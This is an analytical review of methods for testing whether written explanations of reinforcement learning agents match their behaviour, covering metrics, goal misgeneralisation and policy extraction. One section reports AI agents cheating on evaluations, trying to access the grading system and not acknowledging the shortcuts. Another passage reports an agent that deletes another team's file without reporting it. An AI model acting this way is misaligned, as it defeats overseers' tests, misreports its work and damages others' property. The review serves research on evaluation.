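The published formula makes precision more lenient still. For each of SySLLM's key points $k$, it takes the best match with any expert $j$:

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K}\max_j\,\text{match}(k,j)$$

Here $K$ is the set of SySLLM's key points. Under this rule, a false point gets full credit if even one expert accepts it. If each expert had a 20% chance of wrongly accepting a false point, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of three would do so would be 49%.

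However, the researchers don't seem to have used this formula for the published scores. For six of the eight agents, the precision is exactly the plain average of the three experts' scores. The other two figures differ from the average but are too low to be the best match. The formula therefore probably didn't inflate the overall figure of 0.839, and it may be a mistake in the write-up.

The figures for agreement between experts have a problem too. Besides the 70% of identical scores, the paper reports a value of 0.72 for a statistic called Gwet's AC1, which corrects for agreement by chance:

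$$AC1 = \frac{p_a - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_a$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Correcting for chance can only lower the figure, so AC1 can't exceed the observed agreement of 0.70, and with three possible scores it should be at least 0.55. The reported 0.72 is therefore too high for AC1 as usually defined. The researchers may have used a related statistic that gives partial credit when two scores are close. Agreement was still moderate or better.

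The random Crafter agent's summary received the highest precision, 0.929, although it called the agent "predictable". The agent picks uniformly from 17 actions, so no agent is less predictable from one step to the next, and the best possible guess is right 6% of the time. The word is fair in the sense that the agent reliably does badly, but a reader who took it to mean that the agent follows a pattern would be badly misled, and the high precision score does not reflect this problem.

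The evaluation lacks a baseline. Nearly any summary of a trained Unlock agent, whether generated or written by an expert, will mention finding the key, going to the door and opening it. The researchers could have scored the short-sighted agent's summary against the points that experts wrote about the goal-directed agent. Recall that stayed near 0.687 would mean the overlap mostly reflects the task, whereas a drop to 0.3 would mean the summaries capture something specific to each agent.

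### The user study

Admoni and colleagues recruited 200 people online and kept 192 after excluding those who failed an attention check or finished implausibly fast. Each participant watched a 120-second video of either the goal-directed or the short-sighted Unlock agent, then rated two explanations of its behaviour: SySLLM's text and a set of clips chosen by a version of HIGHLIGHTS that favours variety. Participants rated the text higher on all eight questions, which covered qualities such as clarity, completeness and accuracy. When asked to choose, 75.5% preferred the text (95% interval about 69% to 82%).

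This is convincing evidence that people like the text better, but much weaker evidence that the text is true, even though participants were asked about accuracy. One participant had noticed the agent turning at seemingly random corners and was pleased that "the summary explains why", but had no way of knowing whether the explanation was right. Zhang and colleagues also found in interviews that people can like an explanation that doesn't fit the agent. Showing some participants the wrong agent's summary would have revealed how much the accuracy ratings depended on accuracy.

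The second task came closer to a swapped-summary control. For each of the three Unlock agents, one group received a text and the other a set of clips, and participants chose which of three 20-second videos showed the same agent. Both groups did better than the one in three expected from guessing, so the texts contain some information about which agent they describe. But part of the task was easy, because telling the random agent from a trained one requires only a general impression of competence.

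The text and the clips produced no significant difference in correct answers for any of the three agents. That doesn't show that they work equally well, because each group had only roughly 96 people. If 60% to 80% of them answered correctly, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 16 to 20 percentage points or more.

For the short-sighted agent, people who read the text were significantly more confident in their answers than people who watched the clips (p = 0.0008), but not significantly more likely to be right. SySLLM had described this agent as following a right-wall method, a specific and memorable claim that nobody had checked against the agent's turns.

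## Correct numbers, wrong mechanism

A policy determines its outcome metrics, but different policies can have the same metrics. For example, the left-hand and right-hand wall-followers in Unlock can have identical metrics.

Write $m(\pi)$ for the true metrics of a policy $\pi$, without any sampling error. If a checker measures the value $v$, the agent's policy could be any member of the set

$$\Pi_v = \{\pi : m(\pi) = v\}$$

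The value proves a claim only if the claim is true of every policy in this set, and disproves it only if the claim is true of none of them. If the claim is true of some and false of others, the metrics may make it more or less likely but can't settle it.

### A seven-cell corridor

For example, suppose an agent starts in cell 4 of a row of seven cells and can step left or right. It succeeds if it reaches the goal in cell 7, at the right-hand end, within 20 steps. Walking straight there takes 3 steps and earns $1 - 0.9 \times 3/20 = 0.865$ under MiniGrid's reward rule.

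A policy with no memory and no randomness has one direction for each of cells 1 to 6, so there are 64 possible policies. To succeed, the agent has to step right in cells 4, 5 and 6. It then never visits cells 1 to 3, so its directions there make no difference, and the eight successful policies have identical metrics. The other 56 all fail, with a success rate of 0, a length of 20 and a reward of 0.

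A perfect score shows that the agent steps right from the middle, because all eight successful policies do, so the claim that it starts by stepping left is false. But the score doesn't show whether the agent would step right in every cell, which only one of the eight policies does.

"Go right" and "go to the goal" are even harder to separate. Both mean stepping right in all six cells, so in this corridor they are the same policy, and even a complete log of the agent's actions could not distinguish them. They differ only if the goal moves. Suppose it is at the left-hand end in half of the episodes:

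| Policy | Goal always on the right | Goal on the left half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Go right | Success 1, length 3, reward 0.865 | Success 0.5, length 11.5, reward 0.43 |
| Go to the goal | Success 1, length 3, reward 0.865 | Success 1, length 3, reward 0.865 |

A drop to 0.5 would refute "go to the goal", but it wouldn't establish "go right". With the goal on the left, there are again 56 ways to fail. Eight take the agent to the right-hand end, and in the other 48 it moves back and forth between two neighbouring cells until time runs out. All 56 produce the same metrics, so a checker would also have to record how far right the agent went.

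### Measuring how differently two agents behave

Several research groups have looked for numbers that capture behaviour better than a score does. *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit* (Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki, 2020) compared methods of measuring the distance between two policies. Comparing average returns takes little computation, but it gives a distance of zero for two optimal policies that take different routes.

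Comparing the actions that two policies choose in each state can be a misleading alternative, as the corridor illustrates. The eight successful policies behave identically from the usual starting cell, but two of them can disagree in three of the six cells because the agent never visits those three. Changing the direction in cell 4 alone, however, turns a policy that always succeeds into one that always fails. Kanervisto and colleagues add that if the environment is random enough, agents with very different policies move around in much the same way.

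They recommend comparing the states that agents visit. A simple version uses $p_i(s)$, the share of its time that agent $i$ spends in state $s$:

$$d(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_s \lvert p_i(s) - p_j(s) \rvert$$

The distance is 0 if the agents divide their time identically and 1 if they have no states in common. Suppose two agents cross an empty five-by-five room from one corner to the opposite one. One goes along the top and down the right side, and the other goes down the left side and along the bottom. They take the same number of steps and earn the same reward. Each visits nine tiles, but they share only the first and the last, so the distance between them is 7/9, or 0.78.

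Counting states is impractical in complicated tasks. In a walking task with 24 numbers in each observation, it exhausted 64 gigabytes of memory. The proposed method fits a set of bell curves to the states that all the agents visited, then shifts the curves to match each agent. Across five control tasks, it gave more stable distances than simpler methods did when there were few episodes.

Kanervisto and colleagues tested whether the distances were meaningful by checking that they correlated with differences in return. This is a sensible first check, but it only shows that the method can find differences that the return already reveals. Their evidence that the method also separates agents with equal returns is a small gridworld example.

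Comparing the states that two agents visit ignores the order of those states. An agent that circles a room clockwise and one that circles it anticlockwise can spend equal time on every tile. The distance between two agents' states also can't show which description fits which agent, but a large distance suggests that a summary of one may be false of the other.

That warning applies even to agents from the same training method. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran standard training methods ten times on each of 18 simulated movement tasks. Returns were high, but the policies differed greatly. In a task where a simulated cheetah has to run, agents from three training runs started from the same position. One made a small hop, another began by walking, and the third made a medium hop followed by a larger jump. Similarly, two training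 runs on the board game Diplomacy earned equal reward but produced different behaviour.

Hussing and colleagues measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is large when one policy often takes actions that the other almost never takes. They calculated it only for states that the trained agents visit, so unvisited states like cells 1 to 3 don't affect it. But a large divergence need not mean that the behaviour looks different. If both policies choose a number from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the centres of the curves are $\delta$ apart, then

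$$D_{KL} = \frac{\delta^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

If the two agents' action distributions have centres 0.1 apart, the divergence is 50 when both standard deviations are 0.01 and 0.5 when both are 0.1. Making both agents' actions ten times more variable therefore cuts the divergence by a factor of 100 without bringing their typical actions closer.

The researchers' technique for making training runs more alike encourages randomness when the agent's estimates of future reward are uncertain. It reduced the divergence by a factor of about 100 with little loss of return. Randomness alone could have caused that reduction, so they also measured the distance between the agents' actions and found that it fell substantially too.

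### Different strategies or different abilities?

Two agents can also behave differently because one is worse at the task. In *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021) tried to separate differences in ability from differences in preference, using simulated cars that had to merge into an occupied lane. A cautious agent slowed down and merged behind the other car. Agents with a larger reward for making progress sped up and merged in front. Both kinds merged competently, so a success rate would hardly distinguish them.

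The researchers ran pairs of agents for 1,000 episodes and recorded each state in which the two chose different actions. From each of these states, they let both agents continue separately for up to ten steps. They classed a disagreement as strategic if each agent's reward estimates strongly favoured the action it chose, the two agents had similar estimates for the state where they disagreed, and the states they ended up in were rated about equally highly, each by that agent's own estimates.

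| Pair | Disagreements | Strategic disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious agent and an agent that merges in front (three pairs) | 2,464 to 2,779 | 182 to 927 |
| Two agents with the same training (four pairs) | 1,843 to 2,910 | 0 |
| Competent agent and a poorly trained one (four pairs) | 2,001 to 3,000 | 0 |

The total number of disagreements doesn't show whether two agents have different strategies, because agents with the same strategy disagreed about as often as agents with different ones. The three conditions worked well here, and the cars' speeds and positions confirmed the results. But the researchers chose the cut-offs by hand and compared only one pair of agents for each setting.

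Their system also wrote an explanation from the strategic disagreements. The explanation described the cautious agent as preferring smaller values of four variables, including speed, and a larger value of a fifth. This may be accurate, but few readers would work out from it that the agent merges behind the other car.

### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a platform game with randomly generated levels, in which the agent starts on the left and gets a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. It learned to get there reliably. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles.

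They called this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. An agent that got stuck or died would have lost its skills instead. Both kinds of failure can lead to a low reward, just as all 56 failures in the corridor have the same metrics.

To tell an agent pursuing some goal from one following an arbitrary rule, Langosco and colleagues compared how probable the agent's path was under each explanation. In a small gridworld, a policy that went to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and failed from a new starting point. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments.

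The CoinRun agent might have learned to move right, or to head for the wall at the end of the level. To test this, the researchers made the wall passable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times that it got there.

The critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. An explanation based on these estimates would have misdescribed the agent's behaviour by treating the wall as its goal. This could be a problem for methods such as HIGHLIGHTS, which uses an agent's reward estimates to choose video clips.

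In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests and received a reward only for opening chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display. "Collects as many keys as possible" fits both situations better than "collects keys to open chests", which would have been a natural summary of the training episodes.

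A success rate can mislead even when the test puts the coin in a new place. In *CoinRun* (2023), a conventionally trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because an agent can easily run into a coin by accident. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small lead might come from having learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. If so, the 59.13% is no evidence that the agent was looking for the coin.

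### Which goal an agent learns

More varied training often helps. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level, and the resulting agent could find coins anywhere.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that agents in gridworlds could still learn the wrong goal even when training used randomly varied layouts. In the corridor, suppose the goal is on the left in only 1% of episodes. "Go right" then has a success rate of 0.99, a mean length of 3.17 and a mean reward of 0.856, compared with 0.865 for "go to the goal". The difference in reward is only 0.009, so the training signal for correcting the behaviour is weak. An evaluator would see about five failures in 500 episodes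 and could easily mistake them for occasional clumsiness.

The paper recommends training the agent to minimise its greatest regret, which is the largest gap in any layout between the best possible return and the agent's own. For "go right", the gap is 0.865 when the goal is on the left, however rarely that happens. In the experiments, regret-based methods were more robust but did not always find the ideal policy.

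Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what goals agents acquire from different kinds of training. They first analysed 108 agents that had learned to reach a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. Some had trained on one object, and others on one object followed by another. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, for 100 episodes per pair. In most of these tests, the agent had trained on neither object.

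The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly. The researchers gave each object $A$ a score $s_A$ for each agent and modelled the chance of choosing it over object $B$ as

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

These scores correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the pairs that the researchers had left out of the score calculation. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, and reversing the stages could change the final preferences significantly. Two agents whose training ended with the same goal can therefore behave differently when they meet other objects.

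We can't safely assume that shape matters more than colour to a particular agent, though. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time.

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts, with good accuracy, an agent's choices from its training history. SySLLM's log contains no training history, so the language model that writes the summary can't use it. If every logged episode contains a single red cross, the agent might be seeking red crosses, any cross or anything red, and all three descriptions would fit its perfect score.

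### Passing the test without solving the task

Language-model agents can reach a high score by a shortcut, such as finding a published answer. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models the same 23 security puzzles and checked the record of every attempt. The models cheated in 78 of their 210 passes. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% when passes that involved cheating were counted as failures.

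The researchers repeated the test with an added instruction to solve the puzzles legitimately. The table shows the results for four models:

| Model | Passes without the instruction | Clean passes | Passes with the instruction | Clean passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 17 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19 | 11 | 19 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 11 | 9 |

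Without the instruction, three of the models had the same pass rate, but one of them had almost twice as many clean passes as another. The description "solves most of these puzzles" would have been true of GPT-5.5 but false of Claude Opus 4.8.

Claude Opus 4.8 may still have been able to solve them. With the instruction, it passed 20 puzzles without cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues treat the clean pass rate as a measure of genuine capability, but it is better evidence of what an agent did than of what it could have done, because a model that looks up an answer might also have been able to work it out.

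(It's debatable whether "cheating" is the right word when nobody had told the agents not to search for solutions, and the researchers had given them a search tool. But a summary claiming that the agent found the security flaw for itself would be wrong either way.)

The UK's AI Security Institute found attempted cheating in every model it examined for *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than others. In one case, the institute accidentally set an impossible task, and the model persistently tried to access the evaluation system instead. A pass on such a task would prove that the model had taken a shortcut, because no legitimate policy could solve it.

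AISI also found that, when asked, the models did not consistently acknowledge their cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it. An explanation based on the agent's own account could therefore leave out the shortcut, and the pass rate would not reveal the omission.

How often agents cheat varies widely between models. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. The share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The highest was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

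Subtracting these rates from a pass rate doesn't give the rate of passes without cheating, because some of the runs with cheating may have failed. Suppose an agent passes 60% of its runs. If it cheats in 0.8% of them, between 59.2% and 60% of all runs are clean passes. If it cheats in 62.8%, between 0% and 37.2% are. Narrowing that range requires checking the same runs for both success and cheating, as Kouremetis and colleagues did.

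Cheating also depends on the situation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents in total. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammates' work. Among agents that had seen the system accept a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated. An explanation that accurately describes an agent working alone could therefore fail to describe the same agent in a team.

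### When only the outcome matters

Some users may not care how an agent succeeds. If the goal is always at the right-hand end of the corridor, an agent that always moves right is as useful as one that moves towards the goal. As long as conditions stay the same, the success rate predicts future success well, whatever the mechanism.

This reasoning still holds if conditions change a little. Suppose an agent has a success rate of 0.93 and at most 5% of future episodes will be unfamiliar. If it fails all of those but does as well as before in the rest, it will still succeed in at least 88% of episodes ($0.95 \times 0.93$). A user who can accept 88% doesn't need to know the mechanism.

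But the metrics have to cover everything the user cares about. Average return doesn't distinguish between the two breakfast robots that Flageat and colleagues imagined. Faisal gives an example from Gray Swan's tests, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent did well if judged only by the space it freed, but it deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

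A success rate is also a poor guide when conditions may change by an unknown amount. The CoinRun agent succeeded reliably until the coin moved. Vaid's agents all faced tasks with the same kind of automated check, but the share that cheated depended heavily on what they had seen their teammates do.

Users who care only about outcomes in familiar conditions have a good reason to use the agent, but not to believe a written explanation of it. They could read the success rate and ignore the explanation. An explanation is most useful for predicting what the agent will do when something changes, and testing that prediction usually requires making the change. Someone who trusts the description "goes to the goal" might move the goal to the left end of the corridor and find that the agent still walks right.

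## Running the explanation as a policy

Someone who reads that an agent "follows a right-wall method" could write a program that follows the right-hand wall and run it in Unlock. They could then compare the program's success rate, episode length and reward with the agent's.

The program also allows a comparison of individual actions. Fidelity is how often an explanation, read as a rule, gives the action that the agent really took. In the formula that *ReShap* (2026) uses, $S$ is a set of states, $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\pi_E$ is the policy built from the explanation:

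$$F(\pi_E,\pi)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\mathbf{1}[\pi_E(s)=\pi(s)]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the two actions match and 0 if they don't. High fidelity is evidence that the explanation describes this agent, while high reward is evidence that it describes a good way to do the task. The two measures often conflict in the published experiments.

### Copying a network into a decision tree

The test grew out of attempts to replace neural networks with something a computer could verify. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which copies a trained network's policy into a decision tree. A tree trained only on the network's episodes would not learn how to recover from the tree's own mistakes. VIPER therefore runs the tree as the policy, records what the network would have done in every state the tree reached, and trains a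 new tree on all the examples so far. It repeats this for many rounds and keeps the best tree.

VIPER gives each state a weight, so that the tree learns most from states where a wrong action would be costly:

$$w(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the expected reward if the network acts as usual, and the second term is the expected reward after the worst possible action. This weight is almost the same as the score HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose video clips. The weights made the tree much smaller in the video game Pong, where VIPER needed 769 nodes to match the network's perfect score and a method without the weights needed 7,967.

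A tree can score perfectly and still behave differently from the network it came from. In a simplified version of Pong, a 31-node tree and its network both played perfectly. A formal check then found a fault that the tree had and the network did not. From a starting position near the edge of the screen, the tree's paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball.

In another task, a decision tree with a single yes-or-no test kept a pole balanced on a moving cart for the full 200 steps, matching the network's perfect score. That doesn't mean the network applies the same test.

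Nobody can follow an extracted policy with 769 nodes in their head, so *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) also scores policies by how hard it would be to work out the next action by hand.

### From a question to a set of rules

In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues ran written explanations in the same way. They started with trained agents for three standard control tasks and a telecom simulation, and stored about 10,000 steps of each agent's behaviour in a database.

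When a user asks a question such as "When will you uptilt?", the language model's only role is to turn it into a database query that retrieves the states in which the agent took that action. The researchers also tried using three models to summarise the data, but the summaries left information out.

Next, the system replaces each variable's numbers with levels, fitting a small decision tree to find the cut-off values that best separate the agent's actions. With two levels, a speed becomes "low" or "high", and the experiments used up to seven levels. The system then groups similar states into clusters. Within each cluster, it keeps only the most frequent combinations of levels, typically enough to cover 70% of the states. If a variable has the same level in every remaining combination, it becomes part of that cluster's condition. A template puts the conditions into words, with "and" inside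 a condition and "or" between conditions.

To run the explanation, the system turns each condition back into a weighted rule. The weight that worked best is the proportion of matching states in which the agent took the rule's action. In a new state, the system adds up the weights of the matching rules for each action and takes the action with the highest total. If no rule matches, it uses the one whose condition is nearest, measured from the middle of the condition's range.

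Adding the weights can produce odd results. Suppose one condition for pushing right matches with a weight of 0.8, and two overlapping conditions for pushing left match with 0.45 each. The rules push left because those two weights total 0.9, although a reader would probably have expected a push to the right. When the rules perform badly, the conversion may be at fault rather than the explanation.

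Terra and colleagues measure several properties of the text and the rules:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Uncovered states | Share of recorded states that match no condition |
| Duplicates | Number of conditions that appear under more than one action |
| Accuracy | Share of recorded states in which the rules choose the agent's action |
| F1 | For each action, combines the share of the agent's uses that the rules reproduce with the share of the rules' uses that are right |
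| Cumulative reward | Total reward per episode when the rules act |
| Time steps | Length of the episode when the rules act |

Accuracy and F1 measure fidelity, the number of uncovered states measures coverage, and duplicates show where the text contradicts itself. For the three control tasks, the researchers ran ten episodes per setting and divided reward and length by their largest values in each task, so the results below are percentages.

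### Faithful rules with low rewards

In MountainCar, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The car loses one point per step, so its total reward is the negative of the episode length. A reward of −100 means the car never got out.

| Levels | Accuracy | F1 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.9 | 60.9 | −69.7 |
| 3 | 90.0 | 77.5 | −69.9 |
| 4 | 88.2 | 76.4 | −69.8 |
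| 5 | 91.6 | 86.9 | −68.8 |
| 6 | 90.5 | 86.2 | −81.7 |
| 7 | 89.0 | 84.5 | −87.5 |

The rules with six levels are much more faithful by F1 than the rules with two, but an agent following them takes longer to get out. With the usual limit of 200 steps, the average would be about 163 steps with six levels and 139 with two. Five and six levels are almost equally faithful, but their rewards differ by 13 points.

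An action that the agent rarely uses may partly explain the reported F1. The car can push left, push right or do neither. If the two-level rules scored about 91 on two of these actions and zero on the third, their average F1 would be 61, almost exactly the reported figure. Accuracy would stay high if the third action was rare. Adding more levels would then improve the description of that action without helping the car much. Reporting the match separately for each action, as Veronese and colleagues do, would show whether this is the case.

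Fidelity and reward can also improve together. When the researchers adjusted the five-level cut-offs to raise F1, F1 rose from 86.9 to 88.9 and reward rose from −68.8 to −63.4.

The reversal is larger in LunarLander. Autonomous Policy Explanation, an older template method that the researchers criticise as rigid, produced more faithful rules than their own method, with an F1 of 35.1 against 28.9, but those rules earned a lower reward, −69.2 against −35.2. Both sets of rules performed poorly, losing points overall and choosing the agent's action in little more than 40% of states.

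In CartPole, another version of the pole-balancing task, the rules matched the agent's action in 73% of states but kept the pole up for only 17% of the maximum time.

The telecom simulation has seven base stations whose antennas an agent can tilt up or down by one degree at a time. The reward depends on the strength and quality of the signal that 10,000 simulated users receive. This is the only task for which the researchers also published the original agent's reward:

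| Policy | F1 | Reward over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | – | 11.08 |
| New method, two levels, fewer duplicates | 59.3 | 10.88 |
| Older method, two levels | 60.2 | 10.54 |
| New method, six levels, adjusted for F1 | 70.7 | 10.10 |
| New method, six levels | 69.5 | 9.94 |

The least faithful rules earned 98% of the agent's reward, and the most faithful earned 91%. Terra and colleagues sensibly recommend six levels for explaining the agent and two for replacing it. But the table has no margins of error and no baseline in which the antennas never move. The 98% would be unimpressive if motionless antennas earned nearly as much reward as the agent.

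### Why a few states decide the reward

Bastani and colleagues constructed an example in which fidelity and reward are almost completely separate. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor with ten cells on either side. It walks nine cells left and then steps down through an exit, for a reward of 33. The right end of the corridor has a slightly lower reward, say 32.5.

A rule that always goes left copies the first nine of the agent's ten moves, so its fidelity on the agent's path is 90%, but it misses the exit and earns no reward. Always going right earns 32.5, even though it copies none of the agent's moves and has a fidelity of 0%. In a longer corridor, the always-left rule would still miss the exit, but its fidelity would be even closer to 100%.

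Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, gives an exact formula for the reward that a copy loses. It applies to an agent that always takes the same action in the same state, and to rewards that shrink by a factor $\gamma$ with each step of delay:

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_E)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s\in D}d(s)\,A(s)$$

$J$ is the expected total reward, and $D$ is the set of states where the agent's action differs from the one the rules prescribe. $d(s)$ is the share of time the agent spends in state $s$, with earlier steps weighted more heavily. $A(s)$ is the extra reward expected from taking the agent's action once in state $s$ and then following the rules, compared with following the rules from the start.

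Fidelity depends only on how often the rules and the agent disagree, while the lost reward also depends on $A(s)$. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, rules that disagree with the agent 1% of the time, with a loss of 0.5 each time, lose 0.5 in total, while rules that disagree 30% of the time, with a loss of 0.001 each time, lose only 0.03. Terra and colleagues likewise attribute the failures in CartPole and LunarLander to a few critical states in which the rules chose the wrong action.

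Running the rules in place of the agent can also raise the reward. Garrido-Merchán converted networks into programs in the logic language Prolog, then kept only the edits to those programs that raised the reward. The task involved a key and a door and had 16,944 possible states. When the network's training had been cut short, the edited program beat it in all 15 training runs, by 0.100 on average. Some of that gain may come from consistency, since the network chose its actions with some randomness and the program didn't. A program can beat an agent only by acting differently from it, so edits that make the program a better replacement may also make it a less accurate description of the agent.

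Very different kinds of rules can also earn equal rewards. In DoorKey, Garrido-Merchán extracted nine rules about objects and directions, and decision trees based on cell coordinates. Both worked on the eight-by-eight grid used for extraction. On six-by-six and sixteen-by-sixteen grids, the rules still earned 0.947 and 0.988, while the trees earned nothing.

### Programs written without seeing the agent

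Language models can now write good policies for many of these tasks without any information about a trained agent. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, gave a coding agent based on GPT-6 Astra the source code of various environments and had it write programs to play them. While playing, the programs received the same observations as ordinary trained agents. They succeeded in 100% of episodes in four MiniGrid tasks, including DoorKey and Dynamic Obstacles. They also beat two standard reinforcement learning methods in LunarLander, where the rules that Terra and colleagues extracted from a competent agent failed. Judged by reward, a program written without any information about an agent can therefore look like a better explanation of that agent than rules extracted from its behaviour.

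Giving the coding agent demonstrations of successful behaviour did not improve its programs' success rate in BabyAI, a set of tasks in which an agent follows written instructions. The programs succeeded every time without demonstrations and 98.8% of the time with 256.

The programs could also behave quite differently from the trained agents. On one map in the combat game StarCraft, the trained agents won more often than the program but lost 86% of their units, compared with 54% for the program.

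A language model that turns a summary into code can fill gaps in the summary with its own knowledge of the task, which is a serious problem for this test. SySLLM's summary of the goal-directed Unlock agent states that the agent turns towards the nearest key or door, but not what it does when neither is in view. The program has to cover that case, so a capable model will add a sensible search. If the program then opens the door in 93% of episodes, it may have succeeded because of what the model added rather than what the summary described.

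A useful control would be to have the same model write one program from the summary, another from a different agent's summary and a third from the task description alone. The summary has contributed something only if the program written from it is closer to the agent than the other two are. Closeness in actions is a better measure of this than closeness in reward.

### Language models as translators

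Two recent projects score programs by their actions rather than by how well they do the task. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents ROTE, a system in which a language model is given part of an agent's path and writes many short Python programs that might have produced it. The model can first describe the path in words. ROTE runs every program on the recorded observations and gives more weight to programs whose actions match the agent's, and to shorter ones.

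ROTE assumes that the agent does what the program predicts with probability $1-\epsilon$ and otherwise picks one of the other actions. With six actions and an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, the agent's action has a probability of 0.9 if the program predicted it and 0.02 if it didn't. Each wrong prediction therefore divides a program's weight by 45 relative to a program that got that action right, but doesn't rule it out. ROTE has no access to rewards, so a program can't gain weight just by being good at the task.

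*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models can reconstruct 75 hidden programs that play five games, including poker and a tank battle. It measures the distance between the hidden program's actions and the reconstructed program's actions on a scale from 0 to 1. Near misses count as partly right, so betting 90 chips instead of 100 is a much smaller error than folding.

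In one condition, the model writing code to reconstruct the hidden program never saw the games. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, looked at cases where the current reconstruction was wrong and wrote reports on the program's apparent rules. The first model had to rely on these reports, so this condition directly tests how much usable information their prose contains.

| Model writing the code | Distance with recorded games | Distance with written reports only |
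|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.23 | 0.35 |

GPT-5 did almost as well with the reports as with the games themselves. GPT-5.4-mini's distance was 0.35, no better than picking five unrelated programs at random and keeping the closest. In a game of fighting robots, the distances with reports were 0.16 for GPT-5 and 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini. Each model's reports covered its own mistakes, so the two sets differed, but the same summariser wrote them all. A poor result can therefore come from a weak translator rather than a wrong explanation.

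A checker can test the translator separately by describing a known program accurately, having the model turn the description back into code, and measuring how far the result is from the original program. Having several models translate the same explanation would also help. If their programs behave very differently, the explanation probably leaves too much unspecified.

As Rahmani and colleagues acknowledge, even a perfect score wouldn't show that the code works in the same way as the original.

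### Teaching the explanation to a new agent

We can also test an explanation by giving it to an untrained agent, which should learn faster if the explanation contains useful information about how to do the task. Blakeman and Mareschal (2022), in *Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory*, tried this with explanations that were short lists of key moments, not prose. Each entry contained a state, the action the trained agent took there and an estimate of the reward to come. When a new agent came close to a listed state, it used the listed action and estimate.

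In two small gridworlds, new agents given a fully trained agent's list of key memories solved the task after about 250 episodes, whereas the original agents had trained for 1,000. A control group received "shuffled" lists of the same length, drawn at random from the memories that the trained agent had used. These agents learned only slightly more slowly than those with the key memories, and much faster than agents with no list. Most of the benefit in the gridworlds therefore came from having some of the trained agent's memories, and little came from the method's choice of which were key. In a version of MountainCar with continuous actions, the random lists were far less useful than the lists of key memories.

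Although its lists were random, this control kept each state paired with its action. Each list consisted of real memories from a successful agent, including its reward estimates, which Blakeman and Mareschal think may account for some of the benefit. A stricter control would keep the states but swap the actions between them. If new agents still learned quickly, the listed actions could not be the reason.

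Faster learning is also weak evidence that an explanation describes the agent it came from, because any good advice about the task would help. The proper lists also had the advantage of coming from the best of 12 agents in the gridworlds and the best of 50 in MountainCar. Lists taken from the best gridworld agent earlier in its training also led to rapid learning, but the agents that received them generally ended up with lower rewards, even though those lists may have described the half-trained agent accurately.

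## Testing whether an explanation predicts new behaviour

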